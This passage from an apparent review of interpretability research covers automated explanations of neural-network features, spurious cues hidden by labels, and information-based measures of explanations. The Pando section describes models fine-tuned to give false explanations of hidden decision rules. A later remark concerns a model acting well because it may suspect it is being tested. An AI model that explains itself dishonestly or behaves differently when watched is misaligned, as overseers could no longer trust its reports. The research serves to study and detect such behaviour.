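The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Its first two figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

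To find the cue, Marks and colleagues identified a circuit of 67 SAE features that explained the classifier's accuracy. For each feature, they read the passages that activated it most strongly in the Pile, a large collection of general text, and checked which words changed most in probability when they removed the feature. They then removed the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. The classifier was then as accurate on average as when they used the balanced biographies to choose which 55 features to remove, picking those that contributed most to predicting gender. It was more accurate on the worst group (76.0% against 62.9%).

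This study shows that the cue existed and that people could find it, but not that an explanation had hidden it. Marks and colleagues judged the features using general text, which includes many women who are not nurses. They did not test directly for masking. Such a test would have an automated explainer label the same features using only the examples of male professors and female nurses, and count how often it wrote "nurse" for a gender feature.

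Later studies have used the same task to compare methods of removing gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports better results with SAEs specialised for rare concepts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to three language models and gets gender predictions close to the ideal 50%. The 2026 study still used hand-picked gender features, so it doesn't show whether automated labels would have identified them.

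### A neuron with three meanings

The bias can be in the model's training data or in an unrepresentative set of texts that researchers run through the model to explain it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

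Someone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have labelled this neuron "questions about songs", which would have fitted every top example but left out the other two patterns.

Other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions. A clear pattern in the top examples therefore isn't evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

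Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the datasets. A simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations, which suggests that each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The top sentences in any direction then come from the edge of that region, where neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

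This is good evidence that an explanation from one dataset can hide much of what a neuron responds to. It isn't evidence of a hidden spurious cue, because the researchers did not show that BERT relied on any of these patterns to do a task. Also, people identified the patterns, rather than an automated explainer.

Top examples can mislead even within one dataset. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed neurons one at a time from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured how this changed its predictions on each test image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.258% of its total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations, but to dog-like animals at lower ones. The obvious label for its top images, "snow", would hide this second role, though the role is not necessarily a spurious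 cue.

### Printed words, faces and crowds

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, an automated system that describes neurons in vision models. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. It then looks for a description d of these examples E with a high value of

log p(d given E) − λ × log p(d)

The first term is high if people would be likely to describe those regions this way. MILAN estimates that likelihood from 60,000 human descriptions. The second term, with λ set to 0.2, penalizes generic descriptions that people would give to many neurons. This penalty can't show which of two properties a neuron responds to if they always occur together in the images.

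MILAN's developers trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and printed the correct name in the corner of half the training images. The classifier's accuracy was 69.9% on test images without misleading text, but 58.8% on images labeled with randomly chosen names. Of the 1,024 neurons MILAN described, 300 had descriptions containing words such as "text" or "letter". Removing 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when the developers chose how many neurons to remove without using the misleading images.

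Here the explanations exposed the cue, but printed words are easy to see in the highlighted regions, and the developers knew which words to search for in the descriptions.

MILAN's developers also used it to examine models trained on images with blurred faces. Its descriptions still led them to 142 neurons for faces, compared with 213 in models trained on ordinary images. When they inspected these neurons, several seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. A label that said only "faces" would have been true but would have hidden this difference. The study shows that MILAN helped people find these neurons, but it doesn't measure how often MILAN's labels left the difference out.

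One of MILAN's mistakes comes closer to hiding a spurious cue. A person described the image regions that activated a neuron as "the crowd", but MILAN called them "athletes", which often appear with crowds in sports pictures. If a model relied on crowds to recognise athletes, this kind of error would hide it. The MILAN paper lists the mistake as an example of describing the context instead of the highlighted region, but does not test whether the model used crowds this way.

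### How MAIA tests for spurious cues

MAIA is an agent built on GPT-4V, a model that accepts both text and images. It writes short programs to run its own experiments. It often starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and forms a hypothesis about them. It then generates new images or edits existing ones, measures the neuron's activation on each, and revises the hypothesis. For example, it can put a bow tie on a child and on a pet to test whether the neuron's activation depends on the wearer. To limit confirmation bias, it can have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the images without being given the hypothesis.

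MAIA's developers tested it on a classifier for four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed was associated with one type of background, and in the test images these pairings changed. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the final layer and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed whatever the background. A classifier that used only these neurons classified 83.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 73.1% for the original. Selecting 22 neurons with a standard statistical method, using the same unbalanced data, gave an accuracy of 75.7%. With a small balanced dataset, the statistical method reached 86.5%.

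MAIA could separate breed from background without being given balanced data. Its instructions did not specify which background went with which breed, but they listed the backgrounds and defined a neuron as spurious if it depended on anything other than the dog. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can find a cue when told to look for one, but not what MAIA would have written if it had only been asked to describe each neuron.

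MAIA's developers report that it sometimes drew conclusions from too few images. In one case, a single generated underwater scene activated a neuron more than any real image had, and MAIA gave the neuron an overly specific label without testing further. The image tools also failed to follow some instructions, especially for unusual edits such as replacing a person with a vase. The developers conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision, and they warn that a model may be biased even if MAIA finds no bias.

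### Models with known cues

To tell whether an explanation hides a cue, we need to know the cue. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, therefore built 130 artificial models with known cues. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for some other attribute, and gives a lower score when that attribute is missing. One, for example, detects ties but gives a lower score when the wearer isn't a man.

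They also built SAIA, an agent similar to MAIA that tests its conclusion before it stops. If SAIA decides that a teddy bear detector relies on educational settings, it generates pictures of teddy bears inside and outside such settings and compares the detector's scores. In this case, the highest scores went to pictures in which a child was interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. When the built-in cues were strong, a GPT-4 judge found SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth than those of simpler methods about 60% of the time. (One of these methods only looked at top images, like MILAN, and another was an agent like MAIA.)

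The clearest case of masking comes from ten extra models with two cues each. One detected benches with high confidence if they were wooden or on a beach. SAIA concluded that this model favoured "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", a description that includes neither cue. The description probably seemed right because park benches are often wooden. Such benches are also roughly what many people would expect an ordinary bench detector to favour.

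SAIA found both cues in only one of the five models where either cue was enough, but in four of the five that needed both at once. The MAIA-style agent didn't find both cues in any of the ten models, though it found one of them in four of the five models that needed both. A description that names only one cue can be true and still hide the other. But ten artificial models are a small sample, and we can't infer from them how often this happens in ordinary networks.

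Agents may also do worse when a cue is unexpected. SAIA's descriptions predicted a model's scores less accurately when the cue reversed a stereotype, as in a tie detector that gives higher scores to ties worn by women. Li and colleagues think this is probably due to biases in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind SAIA. This fits the idea that explainers name the expected cue, but the image generator may also have had trouble with unusual combinations.

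The generator shared some of the stereotypes, and when asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man. If every tie in an agent's test pictures comes with a man, the test can't show whether a detector responds to the tie or the man. To study this, the researchers took a tie detector that relied on the presence of men and varied how often the generator drew them. SAIA found the detector's reliance on men at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men.

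SAIA also found plausible cues in widely used models. CLIP's image encoder recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The study doesn't show that an earlier, more obvious explanation had hidden these cues.

### Telling the two properties apart

One check is to examine the feature on data from another source. Marks and colleagues recognised gender features this way, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets for every explanation. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applies a simple version by counting the sources of each neuron's top passages. Each set of passages came from at least two sources, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still behave differently in other kinds of text.

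A second source of text only helps if it doesn't share the same pairing of gender and profession. Nurses are more often women in most ordinary text, so a larger collection could still support the wrong label. Counting the male nurses and female professors in the data is therefore more useful than counting the sources.

If there are too few exceptions, we can write some by changing the name and pronouns in a nurse's biography from female to male and leaving the rest alone. If the feature stops firing, it was responding to gender. Changing a professor's biography from male to female tests whether gender is enough to activate the feature without any mention of nursing. If neither change has any effect, the explanation "nurse" becomes much more likely.

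With images, such edits depend on a generator that may have the same bias as the model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) avoids this by using real images that activate a feature least. In a dataset of land birds and waterbirds, comparing these images with the most activating ones exposed a feature for the background. The same method revealed racial bias in a hair colour classifier. It only works if the dataset contains some exceptions to the spurious correlation, but it can find them without anyone guessing the cue first.

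Changing the input shows what a feature responds to, but not whether the model uses the feature. To find out, we have to remove or amplify the feature and see how the output changes. Even this can be inconclusive on biased data: if all the nurses are women, removing either a "nurse" feature or a "female" feature could make the classifier miss nurses. On balanced biographies, removing the "female" feature should help the classifier recognise female professors. We can also check whether removing the feature makes the language model less likely to write "she" or less likely to write "patients".

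In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) shows that a feature's activations are not enough to establish how much it affects a model's answer. Munigety studied features in GPT-2 small that respond to particular names in the task about who gets the drink. When the prompts changed, the features still fired in much the same way but affected the answer considerably less. With fifteen of them removed at once, the model still answered 98% of the test prompts correctly.

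## How can the information in an explanation be measured?

We can measure the information in an explanation by comparing how well a reader predicts a network's behaviour with the explanation and without it. If the predictions don't improve, the explanation is trivial for that reader, even if it is true. Current tools have had mixed results on these tests. In the broadest test, descriptions written from activations added nothing to what a strong language model could predict from the conversation alone.

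### Bits per passage

Let Y be what the reader has to predict, such as whether a feature fires on a passage. Let B be what the reader already knows, and E the explanation. Then

information in E = H(Y given B) − H(Y given B and E)

Here H is the reader's average surprise at the real outcomes. The surprise at one outcome is −log₂ of the probability the reader gave it, so it is 0 bits if the reader was certain of the outcome and 1 bit if the reader gave it even odds. A statement has information in this sense only if it makes the real outcomes less surprising. Measuring content as improbability is different, because it gives a bold statement high content for ruling out a lot, even if the statement makes the real outcomes no less surprising.

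In the "stop" example, the feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. A reader who knows only this rate has an average surprise of

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits per passage

The figure is small because the feature rarely fires, so the reader is rarely surprised. Suppose the reader gets the explanation "the word 'stop'" and also knows that the feature fires on one in ten of the passages that contain it. The reader then knows that the feature doesn't fire on the 9,000 passages without "stop". On the other 1,000, the average surprise is 0.469 bits, or 0.047 bits averaged over all 10,000 passages. The explanation therefore supplies 0.081 − 0.047 = 0.034 bits. The exact explanation supplies all 0.081 bits.

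| Explanation | Reader who knows only how often the feature fires | Reader who also knows that "stop" matters |
|---|---|---|
| any text | 0 | 0 |
| the word "stop" | 0.034 | 0 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 0.081 | 0.047 |

Measured in bits, the narrow explanation ranks above the broad one, as it did with F1 but not with balanced accuracy. Bits are also more sensitive than plain accuracy. A reader who must answer yes or no does best by always answering "no", which is right 99% of the time whether or not the reader has the explanation "the word 'stop'".

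But measuring in bits doesn't solve the problem of rare features. The explanation "The word 'stop'" supplies 42% of the available information here. With a million passages and the same 100 activations, it would supply 68%, because it would rule out so much unrelated text. For a reader who already knows that "stop" matters, it supplies nothing in either case, so the result depends more on what we assume the reader knows than on the units.

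The formula must also assume a realistic reader. For REV, Chen and colleagues take H to be the lowest average surprise that any model of a chosen kind can reach. A reader modeled this way, unlike Carnap and Bar-Hillel's "ideal" receiver, can gain information from an explanation that only points out a pattern in data the reader already has.

### Explanations that give away the answer

This approach developed in research on the rationales that people and models write to justify an answer. A simple test is whether a second model, the simulator, can predict the answer from the question and the explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that the simulator can pass this test without a good explanation, because it may guess the answer from the question alone or the explanation may state the answer. For example, one of their questions is what happens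 to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. "Exhaustion" is one of the options, and the explanation is that if you run too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted".

To deal with guessing, they run the simulator with and without the explanation. For each example,

effect = (1 if right with the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if right without it, otherwise 0)

To deal with leakage, they check whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If it can, they class the explanation as leaking. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is then

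LAS = ½ × (average effect of leaking explanations + average effect of the others)

Suppose that 80 out of 100 explanations leak. On those 80, the simulator's right answers rise from 60 to 76, an average effect of 0.20. On the other 20, its right answers fall from 12 to 10, an average effect of −0.10. Overall accuracy improves by 14 points, but the LAS score is only 5 points because LAS gives the group of 20 the same weight as the group of 80.

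The adjustment can reverse the ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. But the model's explanations had a LAS score of −1.3 points, not clearly different from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7.

Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked the answer in about 85% of cases in this dataset and 97% in another, so they don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. They also found that the best predictor of a high rating from crowdworkers was whether the explanation gave the answer away, and that LAS scores did not correlate well with the ratings. Asking people whether an explanation is good may therefore not show how much they learned from it.

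LAS counts only right and wrong answers, so it misses an explanation that makes the simulator more confident without changing its answer. It is also undefined if every explanation leaks, because one of the two groups is then empty. *RORA* reports this problem with rationales that ended by stating the answer.

### REV and its vacuous baseline

REV measures how much a rationale adds to a vacuous one. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to predict the answer. One model reads only the vacuous rationale, and the other reads it together with the real one. Then

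REV = log [P(answer with both rationales) / P(answer with the vacuous rationale only)]

With base-2 logarithms, a rationale that doubles the probability of the answer scores 1 bit. A rationale that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0.

On commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters did, with rationales written by people first and those that a model wrote before choosing its answer last. LAS scored this last group higher than rationales that the model wrote after answering, but the human raters did not. REV was also very low, at 0.08, for human rationales in a dataset where many of them only follow a template such as "A implies B".

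However, the vacuous baseline already contains the answer, so a good enough model could predict the answer from it with near certainty, and no rationale could then add much. *RORA* found signs of this on yes/no questions. Human-written facts that supported the answer had a REV score of −0.04, while sentences that only stated the answer scored 0.15. Merely restating the question scored 0.44, because the baseline model isn't given the question.

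*RORA* instead uses a baseline that receives the question but not the answer. A small model finds the words in a rationale that reveal the answer, a second model rewrites them to suggest other answers, and the evaluating model is trained not to rely on those words. The human-written facts then scored 0.115, the same facts with the answer added scored 0.119, and the answer alone scored 0.038. Scores for single rationales correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

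Leakage is easier to avoid when an explanation is about a feature or a model's behaviour in general, because the reader can be asked about new inputs whose outcomes the explainer had not seen. A sensible equivalent of the vacuous rationale here would be a list of the tokens in the examples, or the name of the broad class the feature belongs to.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to three tools that read activations: activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and SAE features with automated labels from Neuronpedia. They tested whether the tools help a reader predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt.

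A pipeline called CHIVE searches for suitable behaviour. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and has Claude Opus 4.6 flag anything unexpected. An agent then tries different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function whose inputs were called "max" and "min", and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30.

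Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they involve edits the agent chose to try. The pipeline also writes explanations of the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't use them as the answer key because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

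The reader was another language model, which received the conversation and the statement and estimated the probability that the statement was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. These are the AUCs on 1,294 statements about Gemma:

| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
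| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any reader's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve the prompts.

In a subset of the data, the NLA's descriptions contained at least one clue in favour of the statement in 47% of the cases where it was true and 30% of those where it was false. The clues alone predicted the right answer with an AUC of 0.60, but adding them to the reader's prediction from the conversation changed that prediction's AUC by only 0.001. The clues therefore contained some information about the outcome, but almost none beyond what the reader already had.

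The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation. They explicitly stated the connection between the two, which the reader lacked, in only 3 of 479 true cases.

The test may put internal tools at a disadvantage, because every right answer comes from a prompt edit and so depends on something visible in the prompt. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version, argues in a note that the tools have the best chance of helping where such experiments are impractical. For example, it is hard to build a test in which a model seems to have a real opportunity to kill someone, so it is hard to find out by editing prompts whether the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

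Developers use the tools for questions like this, but usually don't report what a reader could have concluded without them. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, lack this comparison. They suggest separating what is visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

### Could someone have guessed the cause?

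A tool might still help people think of a hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved oddly, including one where Claude replied in Russian to English prompts. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five hypotheses, ten times per model. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least six of the ten attempts.

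For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three. This makes the NLA's lead in that case look less surprising. However, Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally made the causes easier to guess.

Someone who has the right answer on a list of guesses still needs information to identify it. If five guesses are equally likely, a tool that reliably picks out the right one supplies log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. The main CHIVE test measures a similar ability to tell right hypotheses from wrong ones, and the tools did not improve it.

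### Hidden rules and dishonest explanations

In CHIVE, we can't control how much a reader can learn without the tools. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might get ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on entirely different facts.

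For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten decisions and tried to work out the rule, sometimes with the output of one tool on the same ten cases. GPT-4.1 then applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases. These are the shares of decisions it predicted correctly, averaged over the models:

| Evidence added to the ten decisions | Models with no explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
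|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

(To get a model's own explanation, the researchers had it complete a sentence such as "yes, because". Gradients and relevance patching estimate how much each fact affects the decision. The logit lens translates activations inside the model into the words they would produce at its output.)

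The middle column shows why the baseline matters. Relevance patching beat the ten decisions alone by 6.4 points, but asking the model did better, so this gain alone doesn't show that relevance patching revealed something hidden. When the models were silent or dishonest, relevance patching had a real advantage, while SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing stayed close to the baseline.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores for each fact depended on. For the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, these figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens scores largely reflected that the model represents things like brand and colour, which is true whatever the rule is, and anyone who has read the prompt already knows that it mentions them.

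They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. If I is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision, measured with natural logarithms, then for the best possible reader

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

If the tool adds no information beyond the examples, the model's own explanation and the new input, even the best reader gains nothing from it. If it does add information, the limit on the reader's gain can be well above the actual gain. For example, the exact explanation gives 0.047 bits (0.033 nats) to a reader who already knows that "stop" matters. The limit allows a gain of 13 percentage points, but the reader gains only 1, going from 99% to 100%.

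Accuracy can also understate how much information a tool supplied. When the models gave no explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points but raised the F1 score for naming the right facts by 16.8. GPT-5.1 often identified which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds, such as the maximum price.

The weak results for some tools may depend partly on how the models were trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that fine-tuning had damaged the *Pando* models' general ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to become more useful on those whose general abilities improved most. This is a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that the same tools would fail on an undamaged model.

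### Novelty and relevance

An explanation might help a reader predict thousands of activations without being relevant to their question. Researchers who look for patterns in datasets have dealt with this problem by judging relevance and novelty separately from truth.

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues introduced D5, a task in which a system gets two collections of text and a research goal, and has to describe a difference between the collections. If the goal is to compare the side effects of two drugs, a useful answer might be that patients on one drug mention paranoia more often. "Patients mention how they feel" would be true of both collections, so it would fail the validity test, which compares how often a description fits each collection. A valid description can still be useless, so the researchers also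 judge whether it is relevant to the goal, novel and significant.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The method finds SAE features that predict the outcome and has a language model label them. The researchers then test the labels together in one regression, so a label counts only if it improves on the prediction made from the other labels. A second label that means much the same as the first would add little, so the test would also reveal the redundancy in a catalogue that labels 101 features "plural nouns".

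Novelty ratings are less objective than a regression because they depend on what the rater knows. They also can't replace checking whether an explanation is true, since a false explanation can easily be novel.

### Which reader?

The choice of reader can reverse the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other language models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weakest readers predict the effects of prompt edits but made the strongest ones less accurate. The strong readers could already predict well from the conversation alone, and the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

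A true explanation can look worthless if its information is measured with a strong reader. In the extreme case, a reader who can run the model on the edited prompt gains no information from any explanation. *Pando* contains a milder example, in which a simple program that correctly assumed the rule was a decision tree predicted 78.5% of the dishonest models' decisions from ten examples. A reader given the results of relevance patching, but not this assumption, reached 78.7%. Most of what relevance patching added for an ordinary reader might therefore be of little use to someone who already knew what kind of rule to expect.

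We can check whether a null result is due to the reader's strength by looking only at the questions the reader finds hard. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a reader model that reasons in writing before it answers. They kept the 933 statements to which it had given a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 without tools. The tools still didn't help, so the reader's existing knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason they failed.

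A weak reader causes the opposite problem. If it can't follow a long conversation, an accurate summary of it will improve the reader's predictions even if the summary contains nothing from inside the network. The best reader resembles the people who will use the explanation. For a catalogue of features, the reader could already know how often the feature fires and what broad class it belongs to. Also reporting results for a weaker and a stronger reader would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of reader.

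### Surprising but false

A measure of information should not reward an explanation for being surprising and wrong. The formula usually penalizes such explanations, because a reader who believes a false claim will be more surprised by what happens. Suppose a reader takes "the word 'stop'" literally and gives a 99% probability that the feature fires whenever the word appears. The 900 false alarms each add 6.6 bits of surprise, and the average surprise rises from 0.081 to 0.60 bits per passage. For this reader, the explanation has −0.52 bits of information per passage. It has 0.034 bits only for a reader who knows that the feature fires on one "stop" in ten.

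This works only if the reader has to predict what really happened. REV measures how well a rationale supports the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues applied it to two large language models. The models answered 77% and 59% of questions correctly, but their rationales had similar average scores (0.92 and 0.99). For an explanation of a network, the reader should therefore have to predict the network's measured activations or behaviour.

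Training the reader can also undermine the penalty for false explanations. If an explainer is consistently wrong, a reader trained on enough of its explanations can learn to correct them, so even false explanations improve its predictions. For example, an explainer that always stated the opposite of the truth would be perfectly informative to such a reader but would mislead everyone else. Evaluators should therefore use a reader that takes explanations at face value, or test a trained reader on explanations from a source it has not learned to correct.

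## What makes explainers write more informative explanations?

The largest measured gains so far come from using a stronger explainer and from training an explainer on whether text written from its explanations activates the feature. Changing which passages the explainer sees has helped less, at least on the usual scores. Researchers have also shown explainers evidence of how a feature affects the model's output, and had them write several descriptions of one feature. In most of these tests, an explanation scores well if it leads to text that activates the feature, but few of them check which activating text the explanation leaves out.

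### Weak activations and close negatives

A close negative can show that a label is too broad, because the label fits a passage on which the feature doesn't fire. Weakly activating passages help with the opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow, by showing that the feature also fires on something the label doesn't mention. Showing the explainer weak activations may therefore make over-general explanations more common, even if it raises scores.

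Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the passages. They tested each explanation on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, with ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. These are the median scores:

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
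| Equal numbers from each level of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences are small. Explanations written from the strongest activations scored worst on fuzzing and detection but best on the embedding test. They were better at excluding non-activating text but missed more of the weak activations. Explanations written from wider samples covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative, as with the food feature. Being too broad would hardly have lowered their scores, because the non-activating passages were random.

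Other changes to the explainer's input also had little effect. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, but using 60 did not raise it further. Step-by-step reasoning took much longer and did not improve the scores. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they ask for a short summary and tell the explainer not to focus on examples of important tokens. This discourages long lists, but it could also discourage an explainer from naming the one word that matters.

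Close negatives should prevent over-general labels better than random non-activating passages do. If the explainer's 40 passages all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", the label "the word 'stop'" fits them as well as the exact explanation does. Random non-activating passages would rarely contain "stop", but a single close negative such as "the bus stop" would rule out the broad label. But Paulo and colleagues proposed close negatives only for scoring, so their comparisons don't show how much they would help a one-shot explainer.

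### Revising and falsifying explanations

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to fix explanations that are too broad or that overlook a feature's several meanings. They use similarity to find close negatives, which are sentences more likely to falsify an explanation. They also replace the single free-form sentence with a structured explanation made of components, and refine it repeatedly with a tree-based method. In general, a tree lets an explainer follow several revisions instead of committing to one.

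The "stop" feature shows why separate components could help. Suppose an explainer revises its explanation after each of these passages:

| Explanation so far | New passage | Feature | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | "the bus stop" | Silent | Require "don't" before it |
| "stop" after "don't" | "can't stop" | Fires | Allow any negative word |
| "stop" after any negative word | "did not stop" | Silent | Allow only "don't" or "can't" |

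Each passage changes only the explanation's condition on the preceding word. The second revision is too broad, because an explainer that has just found a missing case may generalize from it. A tree could keep the alternative "after 'don't' or 'can't'" at that point.

Ma and colleagues found that both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved explanation quality, and that their close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to features that supposedly represent reasoning but may respond only to cues that often accompany it. The researchers inserted tokens into text to test whether the tokens alone activate a feature, and used a language model to help find counterexamples.

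Agents such as *SAGE* also test and revise rival explanations, but repeated revision is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their one-shot pipeline can explain a million features for $200. The lowest cost Parkhamchuk and Payne reported for their agent was $0.39 per feature, or $390,000 for a million. The agent's cost includes experiments and scoring, but the difference is still large enough to limit revision to features that someone particularly wants to understand.

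### Training an explainer on activations

Researchers can instead pay for the feedback once, during training. *SAEExplainer* presents a verbalizer that receives a feature's direction and writes an explanation of the feature. It starts as an instruction-tuned version of the subject model, and its training has three steps:

1. The explainer learns to imitate the default labels on Neuronpedia, which GPT-4o mini wrote.
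2. It writes several candidate explanations for each of a new set of features. Another model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
3. Training makes the best candidate more likely and a near miss less likely. The near miss is the highest-scoring candidate that is still clearly worse than the best one.

The second and third steps then repeat with the improved explainer. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using features that the explainer had not seen in training:

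| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| Trained explainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Generative accuracy measures whether text written from the explanation activates the feature. The input score measures whether such text activates it more than neutral text does. For the output score, a judge sees three sets of texts and has to pick the set that the model wrote while researchers amplified the feature.

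Replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude raised generative accuracy by 19 points, and the trained explainer added another 6. That is still impressive for a model with 9 billion parameters that started by copying GPT-4o mini's labels. The training rewarded something close to generative accuracy, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well on that measure rather than from writing better explanations. The trained explainer's higher output score is better evidence of a real improvement, because the reward did not include the feature's effect on the output. On the other layer tested, however, labels from Claude and GPT-5 had slightly higher input scores than the trained explainer's (86.3 against 84.3).

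One feature shows how the explanations changed during training. After the first step, the explanation was "HTML tags and their attributes", which had a generative accuracy of 0. After the first round of training on activations, it was narrowed to the opening HTML tag for a table footnote, but still scored 0. After the second round, the explanation was the opening and closing tags for superscript, which scored 1.

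The first explanation scored 0 even though superscript tags are HTML tags. The model that wrote the test texts presumably chose other tags, so the result shows that the label was too general, not that it was false. The second zero counts against the footnote tag. The perfect score supports superscript tags, but a further test with subscript tags would show whether the feature distinguishes between the two. (The evidence that improved the label came from training on other features, so the explainer did not revise it in response to these particular results.)

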